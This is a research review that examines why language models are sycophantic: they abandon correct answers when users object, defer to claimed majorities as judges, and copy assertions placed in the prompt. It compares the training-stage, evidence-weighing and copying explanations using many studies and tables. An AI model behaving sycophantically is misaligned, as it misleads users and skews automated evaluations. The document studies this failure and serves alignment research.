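### Did preference training create the habit?

If training on approval created the habit of agreeing, base models should mostly lack it. Perez and colleagues found about as much sycophancy in models without reinforcement learning as in models with it. They suggested that internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*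 (2026) that those models showed little or no sycophancy, and that only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The base model davinci, for example, agreed about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Readers wondered whether Anthropic had already trained its supposed base model to imitate a polite, helpful assistant, as it had in other work. Perez replied that it had not done so for the paper. Another suggestion was that the two analyses had scored answers differently, but rescoring the OpenAI models made little difference, and the conflict was never resolved.

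Since then, the term "base model" has become less clear. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training. They gave each model a moral judgement as its own earlier answer, had a user state the opposite opinion, and measured how much more often the model switched its answer than it did after a neutral remark. For OLMo-3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps in the middle of training, when the developers added data containing instructions. That was well before the model became an assistant. For Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until the first stage of assistant training. Across 29 of the models, the later stages changed the difference by a median of 11 points, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

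*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct support for the view that this behavior comes from assistant training. It compared the base and assistant versions of five model families under seven kinds of misleading cue, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but got wrong in the direction of the cue with it. The count rose from 11 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to about 5,950 for the assistant, from 62 to 5,220 for Gemma, from 95 to 5,630 for Mistral, and from 280 to 7,150 for OLMo-2.

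Qwen2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 such errors in the base version and 3,680 in the assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its training text and write some of it. This may be why the base version behaves like an assistant, though Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this.

This study is less clearly about pleasing anyone, because only one of its seven cues is a suggestion from the user. The others include irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. Assistant training may have made the models more responsive to everything in the prompt, including opinions.

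The main change in OLMo-2 came before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning, when a base model learns to imitate example responses to users' requests. In that stage, the share of known answers that the model gave up rose from 5.3% to 57.7%.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found the same pattern more widely. They ran three tests on three open models at each stage of training. The first test counts correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects, the second uses the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, and the third is ELEPHANT. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores in percent.

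| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 3B | 66 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| Abandoned answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Abandoned answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
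| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 48 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the opinion questions, OLMo 3's score rose most in its final stage, a further round of reinforcement learning after preference training.

The ratings may still have had an indirect influence. Much of the data for supervised fine-tuning consists of responses from commercial assistants that were trained on preferences. A small open model that imitates those responses could inherit their agreeableness without learning from ratings directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also found that, in all three model families, preferred responses in the training data leaned more toward sycophancy than rejected ones.

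Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B emerged during direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred responses, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples raised it at least as much as direct preference optimisation did, so the contrast with bad examples seems to matter. But Blank and colleagues describe the agreement as passing from a teacher model to the model in training, which differs from raters rewarding it directly.

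Part of the dispute may arise because researchers have been measuring two different behaviours: following a claim placed next to the question, and giving in when the user objects to an answer. Yao and colleagues tested both in 13 versions of five models. A claim in the prompt influenced every base model, and a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable stranger's. This ranking mostly remained after assistant training. But when the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models kept their answers, while every assistant gave up more of them than its base model did.

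Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A claim changes an answer only if it shifts the log-odds by more than the model's lead for its own answer. If a claim adds 2 to the log-odds of the wrong option, it will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Assistants tend to have larger leads than base models, so the same shift changes fewer of their answers. An assistant can therefore look more independent than a base model even when the claim shifts its log-odds just as much.

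This doesn't reconcile all the findings. Yao and colleagues found that assistants changed their answers less often than their base models when claims were placed next to the question. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite for Llama, Mistral and OLMo-2, by a very large margin. The two teams used different prompts, but Yao and colleagues found that putting base models in a chat format made little difference, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

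Training a model to be an assistant often makes it agree with users more, especially after they object, but human ratings are not clearly the main reason. It is harder to explain the behavior of model judges this way, because a judge usually sees the endorsement alongside the question, and Yao and colleagues found deference in that setting before any assistant training.

### From the user's opinion to someone else's

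Research on sycophancy mostly measures agreement with the user, while the endorsement in a judge's prompt usually comes from strangers or an earlier evaluator. Someone who thinks models follow endorsements because they were trained to please could argue in two ways that the research still applies.

Training may produce a general habit of agreeing. Most opinions in an assistant's training conversations probably belong to the user, so the model may never need to learn whose opinions it is rewarded for matching. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics would apply equally to a stranger's view, provided that replies matching it scored higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some spillover of this kind in 14 models. A profile of the user placed before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical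 text slightly lowered it.

However, Gupta and colleagues found no single internal pattern behind the seven cues they studied. The patterns overlapped strongly in Qwen but not significantly in Llama or OLMo-2, though the study didn't include endorsements by a third party. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which hold no conversation, and two of them followed a claimed majority far more often than the language model they came from. This is also hard to explain as a habit of pleasing people. If the habit is so general that a model agrees with any statement by anyone, it may be hard to distinguish from copying. The remaining difference is that the habit should come from rewards and be weak or absent in base models.

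Alternatively, the model may infer the user's own view from the endorsement. A user who mentions that 90% of people prefer B may well prefer B too, or hope to hear that B is better. Shapira and colleagues already count beliefs that a user only implies, for instance through a loaded question. This version makes the sharper prediction that a model trained to please should move away from B if the user writes, "Most people prefer B, but I think they're wrong."

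Parikh's results give some reason to doubt that models make this inference consistently. "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "I've settled on Luna" reveal much the same preference, but many newer models agreed less after the first and more after the second. The inference is also less natural in an automated grading prompt, where the user has asked for a fair comparison and listed the criteria. A model would best please that user by ignoring the majority and judging the answers.

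## The case that models treat endorsements as evidence

Even a judge meant only to pick the better answer has reason to consider a majority's opinion, because other people are often right. On this view, a model that follows an endorsement is acting like a sensible person who has heard a second opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make the fullest recent case for this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that models revise their answers using whatever information a prompt supplies, including the user's opinion. Deference is then a mistake when the model gives that opinion more weight than it deserves.

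It is fairly easy to show that a careful reasoner would often move toward an endorsed option, but much harder to show that language models do so for the same reason.

### How far an endorsement should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. In its odds form, for two options A and B, it is:

odds of B after = odds of B before × P(endorsement of B | B is better) / P(endorsement of B | A is better)

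Suppose a judge has read two answers, A and B, and thinks each is equally likely to be better, so the odds that B is better are 1 to 1. Someone who picks the better answer 60% of the time then endorses B. This person endorses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better, so the endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The judge should now be 60% confident that B is better.

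Three such endorsers who reached their views independently multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, which gives 3.375 to 1, or about 77%. If two of them copied the first, they would have agreed whichever option was better, so their agreement adds no evidence and the judge should stay at 60%. The same is true of later choices in an information cascade, where people or models follow earlier choices regardless of their own information.

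The same endorser should barely affect a judge who is already 95% sure that A is better. The odds in favour of A start at 19 to 1 and fall to about 12.7 to 1, which leaves the judge 93% sure. Three independent endorsers of B would lower this to 85%, and reversing the verdict would take eight. A single endorser should reverse a choice between two options only if the endorser's reliability exceeds the judge's confidence. The Flan-PaLM models that accepted a professor's claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 clearly broke this rule.

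Most endorsement cues are harder to assess because they leave out the numbers needed to apply the rule. "70% of people believe that B is better" could describe ten people or a million. If ten people voted independently and each was right 60% of the time, a split of seven to three would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and justify 84% confidence. With 100 such people, the multiplier would be about 11 million. If they had all repeated one person's opinion, the multiplier would be only 1.5. The cue could justify anything from a slight preference to near certainty, so without further assumptions we can't tell whether the 22-point excess that Ye and colleagues' data show for GPT-4-Turbo was too large.

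The judge should also give less weight to endorsements that repeat information it already has. If the endorsers read the same two answers and tend to make the same mistakes as the judge, their opinion adds little to the judge's own assessment. An endorser who ran the program or tasted the bread has information that the text does not contain.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a shift is justified. They do not assume that models calculate anything like it, and they note that earlier research often found models departing from it.

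### Why an endorsement matters when quality is fixed

A judge estimates an option's quality from a text that it may misread, so an endorsement can be evidence even in these experiments, where it doesn't change the option or its quality. If a judge thinks a program is probably correct and then learns that a competent reviewer rejected it, the judge should become less confident.

The experimenter invented the majority and usually attached it to the worse answer, so the claim is misleading within the experiment. Elsewhere, what most people prefer is often a little better than the alternative, and a model has no obvious way to distinguish this prompt from those cases. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore propose judging a shift by the support available when the model made it. An answer can be wrong despite good evidence or correct without it. By this standard, a fall in accuracy under a false cue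 does not show that the model reasoned badly.

This defence can excuse almost any shift. If nobody knows how reliable a model considers an endorsement, a large shift can be explained as trust and a small one as caution. The evidence account is testable only if it predicts differences, for instance that an endorser with a better stated track record should have more influence.

### The argument from conversation

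A model may also have reason to take a cue seriously because somebody put it in the prompt. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, clear, relevant and suitably informative. The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson wrote that "communicated information comes with a guarantee of relevance". Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, applied this to psychology experiments. Researchers often give participants useless information on purpose, but the participants have no reason to suspect this, so they work hard to find a use for it, and the researchers record the result as a bias.

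Schwarz's main example is a 1973 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a short description of a man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. Their estimates hardly depended on whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group he came from. Kahneman and Tversky took this to mean that participants neglected the base rate. Schwarz points out that participants were told that psychologists had written the descriptions after interviewing and testing the people, and that experts had made very accurate estimates from them. Participants could reasonably conclude they were supposed to rely on the description.

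In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) tested this explanation with 44 students. Some read that a psychologist had written the description. Others read that a computer had assembled the same description from sentences drawn at random from a file, so nobody had chosen them to be informative. As predicted, the students relied on the description more when they thought a psychologist had written it. In the commentary *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz (2004) concluded that such errors shrink or disappear when participants know that the usual rules of conversation don't apply. Hilton warns in *The Social Context of Reasoning* that researchers who ignore these rules can mistake rational responses for errors.

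A model judge is in a similar position. Its prompt contains a question, two answers, a list of criteria and a line about what most people prefer. In ordinary use, someone would add that line because they thought it should count. The usual pairwise prompt also lists things to ignore, such as the order and length of the answers, but the list doesn't include other people's opinions.

The argument allows for added lines that don't affect the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that a note identifying one assistant as a software engineer had almost no effect on current judges, probably because the note, unlike a majority's preference, doesn't suggest which answer is better.

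The argument applies poorly to text that the prompt's author didn't write. A shopping agent that reads "A popular choice" on a product page is reading the words of a seller who wants to make a sale. The argument also comes close to compliance, the explanation it is meant to replace. Schwarz's participants relied on the description partly because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Similarly, a model that follows a majority because the prompt's author seems to want this is complying, even if it also treats the majority as probably right. An equivalent of the computer condition would help here. If the prompt stated that a program had inserted the line at random, a model that treats the line as evidence should ignore it.

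### MUSE and the role of uncertainty

Bayes' rule implies that uncertain judges should defer more often than confident ones. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) uses this idea to try to separate sycophancy from reasonable deference. Its method, MUSE, measures how uncertain a model is about a question and then how readily the model abandons its answer.

To measure uncertainty, they asked a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times, with the usual randomness in its answers, and calculated the entropy of the results:

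H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples in which the model chose answer a. If all 100 answers are the same, the entropy is 0. A 90–10 split between two answers gives 0.47 bits, an even split gives 1 bit, and an even split among four answers gives 2 bits.

In the second step, the model chose from four options, one of them correct. Guo and colleagues then introduced a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its original answer. They counted every switch, whether or not the original answer was right. The questions covered medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business. They tested six open models and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they used 50 samples per question and a smaller set of questions to save money.

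The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model switched to the new option, for two of the four subjects.

| Model | Economics, zero entropy | Economics, above zero | Diagnosis, zero entropy | Diagnosis, above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.5 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 29.1 | 39.9 | 53.2 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4 | 21.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 67.2 |
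| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Average | 10.1 | 37.6 | 29.0 | 39.6 |

On economics, the models switched on 10.1% of questions when their samples had all agreed and on 37.6% when the samples had disagreed. Llama raises the second average, but its overall switch rate of 9.9% implies that its samples disagreed on only about 4% of questions, or roughly 35. Without Llama, the averages are 10.6% and 31.1%, which is still a large difference. The difference was smaller in the other subjects, at 10.6 points for both medical tasks and 13.7 for business, and some models showed almost none.

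Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and link it to normative influence. They call the rest uncertainty-driven conformity and compare it to informational influence. They argue that earlier studies overestimated sycophancy by counting both together. The overestimate is modest by their own figures, since leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switch rate by only 2 to 3 points in each subject.

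### What zero entropy leaves open

The main difficulty is that MUSE defines any switch by a model with no measured uncertainty as pure sycophancy, on the assumption that such a model can only be going along with the user. The researchers attribute this switching to preference training, but they tested only assistant-trained models and acknowledge that they still need a comparison with base models.

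The prompt in the main experiment did not endorse the new option. It only asked the model to consider that option and re-evaluate the question. A model might take this as a hint that its first answer was wrong, but any request to think again might also make its answers less stable. Hu and Qu found that asking small models to double-check made them abandon about a tenth of their correct answers, even when the request suggested no alternative. MUSE did not include a control without an alternative, and because its models had to choose between the old answer and the new one, any general loss of confidence would show up as a switch to the new one.

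Identical samples also don't prove that a model is certain. If a model has a 3% chance of giving a different answer, it will give 100 identical answers about 5% of the time. That hidden uncertainty is small, and the larger problem is that agreement among samples is a poor guide to what the model knows. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, although inconsistent errors did. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples on difficult science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

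According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), entropy across samples captures the randomness of a model's output but misses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. MUSE is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. Whether a model reasons before answering can also matter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that supplied MUSE's economics and business questions, reasoning raised the chance of two wrong answers to the same question matching from 60% to 75% in the smaller model and from 59% to 77% in the larger one. MUSE's models answered without reasoning, so this doesn't directly distort its results, but it would complicate repeating the experiment with reasoning models.

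Some of the switching at zero entropy could be sound, because a model's answers can be unanimous and still wrong. If those answers are often wrong, it would be sensible for the model to give weight to a reliable adviser.

Further tests by Guo and colleagues support this possibility. Models with zero entropy switched more often when they found the suggested option relatively plausible. They also generally switched more often when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. For Mistral and Qwen, this attribution increased switching only at zero entropy. If the switching were sycophantic, the plausibility of the suggestion should matter less. Deference to experts is more ambiguous, because people also obey authority for social reasons.

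The increase in switching at higher entropy is just as hard to interpret, because sycophancy alone could produce it. As the formula for preference training showed, a reward for agreement has much more effect when the agreeable reply was already fairly likely than when it was very unlikely. Guo and colleagues are therefore wrong to reason that switching would not depend on uncertainty if sycophancy were the only cause. MUSE shows that most of these models switch more often when they are unsure, as the evidence account requires, but it doesn't establish why they switch.

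### Earlier evidence on confidence and conformity

The link between uncertainty and conformity was already known. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Asch's experiment for four families of small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The model answered last, after up to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer. For factual questions, the researchers kept only those the model had answered correctly on its own. Accuracy barely fell when the other participants gave a random mix of wrong answers, so unanimity mattered, not just the presence of a conversation.

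For multiple-choice questions, Zhu and colleagues measured confidence from the probability that the model gave to its original answer, so they didn't need repeated samples. Confidence was higher on questions where the model never conformed than on those where it conformed at least once. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects.

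Other results from the same experiments fit the evidence account less well. When the participants sounded unsure, Gemma and Llama conformed less, as the evidence account predicts, but Mistral and Qwen conformed more. Conformity also fell when the researchers replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence from an organiser saying that everyone so far had chosen that answer. That sentence gives the same information about the group, so a model weighing evidence should have conformed about as much. The number of times the answer appeared seems to have mattered in itself. These are small models from 2024, though, and newer ones may behave differently.

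### Moral judgements and distant opinions

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, July 2026) tested whether models move toward any opinion or only toward opinions close to their own. Eight models rated 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options. Each model then received the same dilemma again, with a reminder of its first answer and an argument for a position one to six points away. The cue therefore combined an endorsement with reasons.

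In six of the eight models, the average rating moved 31% to 50% of the way to the argument's position when that position was at most two points away, and 7% to 24% of the way when it was four or more points away. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a one-point move covers half of a two-point gap but only a fifth of a five-point gap. But the models also became less likely to adopt the argument's exact position as the distance grew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its probability for that position by 39 percentage points when it was two points away, by 11 at three points, and by almost nothing beyond that. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and moved further toward distant positions.

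Wang and Koch argue that a model that valued agreement for its own sake would move toward any view, however distant. The evidence account can explain why models move less toward distant views. If a model gives a nearby position a 10% chance and a distant one a 0.1% chance, an argument that multiplies the odds of either by 5 raises the first to 36% and the second to only 0.5%. But a constant push to please that multiplied the odds by the same factor would also produce this result.

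On 17 factual questions, three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance. Wang and Koch conclude that the effect is specific to moral judgement. But they had kept only questions on which every model clearly favoured the right answer, so the models may have been too confident in those answers to shift much at any distance.

Two further experiments from the study support different conclusions. In one, Wang and Koch attributed an invented earlier answer to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. No model adopted the user's answer more often than the one described as its own. GPT-4o adopted 91% of the answers attributed to itself, 44% of those attributed to the user and 17% of those attributed to another AI. This is some evidence against the view that models follow endorsements mainly out of sycophancy toward the user.

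The evidence account does not easily explain the last experiment, in which a model gave its judgement, read arguments from three peers and then judged again. If the model treated its peers' views as evidence, each additional opponent should make it less confident in its first answer. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, the two least capable models, behaved roughly like this. But GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max were most confident when one peer supported them and two opposed them, more so than when all three agreed with them. Wang and Koch describe such patterns as "inherited rather than rational", meaning that the models have picked up human habits of defending a position. Wang and Koch go too far in saying that the number of people who hold a view is no evidence at all, because several independent opinions are stronger evidence than one. But no sensible weighing of opinions would make a judge more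 confident with one supporter and two opponents than with three supporters.

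## The case that models copy what the prompt asserts

In ordinary text, a name or claim that has appeared once is likely to appear again. A model trained to continue text learns this pattern, and this alone may make it repeat an endorsement. This would explain why the small models tested by Zhu and colleagues conformed more to a list of identical answers than to one sentence reporting the same unanimous opinion.

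In a broader version of this view, the model writes what usually follows a claim of popularity. Bestsellers, for instance, tend to get good reviews, so a model that has learned this pattern might praise a product after reading "most people chose this" without estimating how good the product is.

Experiments have shown that language models are more likely to produce words and sentences that already appear in the prompt. This may be why model judges follow endorsements, but that is still a conjecture.

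### Words that make themselves more probable

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a short piece of text before a factual question and measured how the next word's probabilities changed. For a question about which continent Greece is on, the added text might be a related fact ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". In all five models, words from the added text became more probable, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, appeared in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B as well as in base models. "Promotion" is not evidence about Greece, so the models do at least some copying without weighing evidence.

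The researchers traced the effect to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt stating that the capital of Germany is Moscow, then had it name the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were its second and fourth most likely continuations. Switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads dropped the two words to 53rd and 68th place and barely reduced its other abilities.

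The added text usually shifted the probabilities too little to change the answer. Across the questions about capitals, it cut the right answer's lead over the distracting word from 10.8 to 7.7 in log-odds, and the right answer remained the most likely. Words from false statements gained more probability than words from true ones, so copying also depended on meaning.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models. In the six they studied most closely, a sentence in the prompt made its own tokens about 7.5 times as probable on average. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 74% to 56% after a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. It fell to 46.5% after a sentence that answered the question wrongly, such as "Tokyo is part of France". The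 models' stated opinions also shifted, even when the sentence in the prompt concerned a different survey question.

Assistant training reduced the loss of accuracy more than it reduced the copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average boost to a sentence's log-probability was 2.11 for the base model and 2.14 for the assistant, but a false sentence lowered the base model's accuracy by 57 points and the assistant's by only 24. A likely reason is that assistants favor their own answers by a larger margin, so an equal boost changes fewer of them. Yao and colleagues gave this explanation for the effect of user claims.

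Larger models seem to copy somewhat less, but the findings conflict. Liu and Chu found that the boost shrank slightly with size, except for false statements, where it grew slightly. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that in Pythia, an older family of base models, copying of false statements fell by more than half between the smallest and largest versions, while copying of irrelevant words rose a little. The two studies' false statements may not be comparable, since Liu and Chu's gave a wrong answer to the question that followed.

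None of these experiments involved an endorsement or a model judge. The prompt for a pairwise comparison already mentions both answers several times, so it isn't obvious that one more mention of B would matter much. Simple repetition also can't explain why ChatGPT stopped choosing a system when Koo and colleagues told it that 0% of people preferred that system. Repetition is consistent with the behavior of Vicuna, which kept choosing the system almost as often as before.

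The idea that models continue a pattern of praise for popular things is even harder to test. If popular things attract praise partly because they are good, a model that has learned the pattern has also learned something about quality, and its behavior might look the same whether we call it copying or using evidence.

### Asserting an answer with no one to assert it

Hu and Qu tested the copying account by removing the endorser. They had six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions from seven datasets covering school science, professional knowledge, common misconceptions and four kinds of reasoning puzzle. After each first answer, they gave the model six lines asserting the wrong option it had ranked most plausible, then had it answer again.

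In the speaker-free condition, each line read "The answer is B", under a heading that described the lines only as text that had appeared before the final answer. In the other conditions, the lines came from numbered people, from named peers who spoke more naturally ("I'm fairly sure it's B") or from a panel of expert professors.

With no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. The rate was 57.4% with numbered people, 66.8% with named peers and 79.4% with experts, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. The table shows how the rates differed between models, in percent.

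| Model | No speaker | Numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0 | 48.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 77.8 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1 | 42.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.3 | 61.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 60.9 | 95.4 |
| Overall | 66.5 | 57.4 | 79.4 |

Attributing the answer to numbered people made four of the six models less likely to adopt it. Attributing it to experts made all six more likely to adopt it, though by only 1.6 points for the smallest Qwen model. Models abandoned 19.7% of their answers after six neutral lines. With that as the baseline, the bare assertion had (66.5 − 19.7) / (79.4 − 19.7), or 78%, of the expert panel's effect.

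This is hard to explain if models follow endorsements to please someone, because the speaker-free prompt contains no person or group to agree with. A defender of that explanation could answer that the model attributes the inserted text to the user.

But copying doesn't account for all of the 66.5% either. When the six lines asserted the correct answer that the model had just given, it still abandoned that answer 25.7% of the time. Both copying and weighing the lines as evidence should have made the model more likely to keep its answer. Some of the lost answers therefore seem to occur because these models are generally prone to changing their answers when they read extra text and answer again.

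### What the controls rule out

Hu and Qu ran several controls to find out what the models were responding to. The effect didn't depend on exact wording, since six differently phrased assertions gave a rate of 65.9%. It also didn't require a plausible wrong answer, since the rate was still 60.7% when they picked the wrong option at random.

In a further test, two of the models answered in their own words without seeing the options. They abandoned 75.4% of their correct answers after an assertion attributed to no one, which suggests that they weren't just repeating a letter. However, they also abandoned about 49% after a plain request to double-check. The assertion therefore added only 26.5 points, about half of the 56 points it added in the main experiment.

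In another control, the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, such as "E" when the choices ran from A to D, and the rate fell to 15.2%. Hu and Qu conclude that models need a real answer to move toward, and that a phrase that only looks like an answer is not enough. But their method reads only the probabilities of the available letters, so it would have missed a model copying "E". This makes the control weaker evidence about copying than it seems, though it does show that confidently asserting a nonexistent option doesn't make models switch to some other option.

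The wrong answer had a similar effect when it appeared in a document. The rate was 80.4% for a retrieved reference, 74.8% for an unknown webpage and 67.7% for a log described as corrupted. The log was about as effective as a bare assertion, even though a corrupted log is a poor source.

### Why both sides can claim the result

Hu and Qu lean toward the evidence account. They suggest that models treat repeated text as evidence, and that a source label changes how much weight models give it. Their main support is an experiment with two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that kept six assertions the same and changed only a short label. The models abandoned 97.0% of their correct answers with no label, 98.7% when the label was "an expert" and 91.5% when it was "a person". When the label described the text as an "unrelated random string", the rate fell to 52.0%.

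That drop rules out the strictest version of the copying account, in which only the asserted words matter. A looser version is still possible, because Niu and colleagues had already found that meaning affects how strongly models copy. So the label might weaken the copying without the model estimating how reliable the text is.

The remaining 52.0% is hard to explain as a use of evidence. A random string carries no information about the right answer, so the rate should have dropped to roughly the level produced by neutral lines, about 11% for these models in a related experiment. The models may have treated the label as false, since a random string is very unlikely to read "The answer is B". But a model that treated it as true and weighed the text accordingly would have kept far more of its answers.

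The shifts are also suspiciously large. In the cases where a model switched away from a correct answer, the asserted option started with an average probability of 6%, and the inserted text added 79 points. To move an option from 6% to 85% by Bayes' rule, the text would have to multiply its odds by nearly 90. These averages cover only the cases that flipped, so they overstate the typical effect, but the shift is still remarkably large for six unexplained lines.

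Hu and Qu next varied the number of assertions, again with two models. The prompt either repeated a single line with no speaker or attributed each line to a different named speaker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models abandoned.

| Who asserts the answer | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 91.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 |
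| Different speakers | 51.3 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

One unattributed line had more effect than six people who agreed with each other. Six speakers were also slightly less effective than three, whereas a model that combined independent opinions by Bayes' rule would give six more weight. Hu and Qu warn that the number of agreeing sources is therefore a poor guide to how much independent support an answer has.

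Copying doesn't explain the table well either. If the model were copying, more repetitions should make an answer more likely, yet the rate fell from 91.6% to 74.7% as the same line appeared more often. Hu and Qu think a single line may look like a concise hint, while six identical lines start to look like tampering. If so, the model is responding to what the text appears to be. A lone "The answer is B" could pass for an answer key, which would deserve more trust than a remark from Alice, a stranger.

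The table also leaves the question of independence partly open, because the repeated line has no speaker and so the two rows differ in more than the number of voices. A cleaner comparison would be between one named speaker who repeats a claim and two speakers who each make it once.

It is uncertain how far these findings extend to current models. All six models that Hu and Qu tested date from 2024, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family, the largest model abandoned the most answers. But the language-model judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested moved only 1 to 9 points toward a claimed majority. The tasks differ too much to compare the results directly, and no one has yet measured how far those judges move toward a claim when the prompt attributes it to no one.

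### Repetition against credibility

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran the cleaner comparison on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables that disagreed on a fact about a fictional person, building or event, such as the person's nationality, and had it choose between the two values. Since the facts were invented and equally plausible, the model could rely only on the tables and their sources. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer, and presented every pair in both orders.

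The source of a claim affected the models' answers in sensible ways. Eleven of the 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Copying alone would not produce these preferences, because each answer appeared equally often.

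The researchers then set one government table against social media users in three ways:

- Two different users each had their own copy of the same table. This moved the models by an average of 33.9 percentage points, and all 13 now preferred the users' version.
- One user's table appeared twice. This moved the models by 30.0 points, almost as much, and again reversed their preference.
- Two users shared one table, with both names in its heading. This moved the models by only 6.2 points, and they kept their preference for the government.

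The models responded strongly to a second copy of one user's table, which adds no evidence, and only weakly to a second user, who does add evidence. This supports the copying account better than Hu and Qu's comparison does, because here the repeated claim has a named source and the prompt makes clear that it is the same source both times.

The evidence account can still be defended. A model might overlook a second name in a heading, so the shared table may understate how much weight the model gives a majority. It might also have learned that claims repeated across many documents tend to be true, and have applied that lesson where it doesn't hold. Psychologists find a similar error in people, who judge a statement more accurate after seeing it twice. But a model that makes this error is counting how often a claim appears, which is very close to copying.

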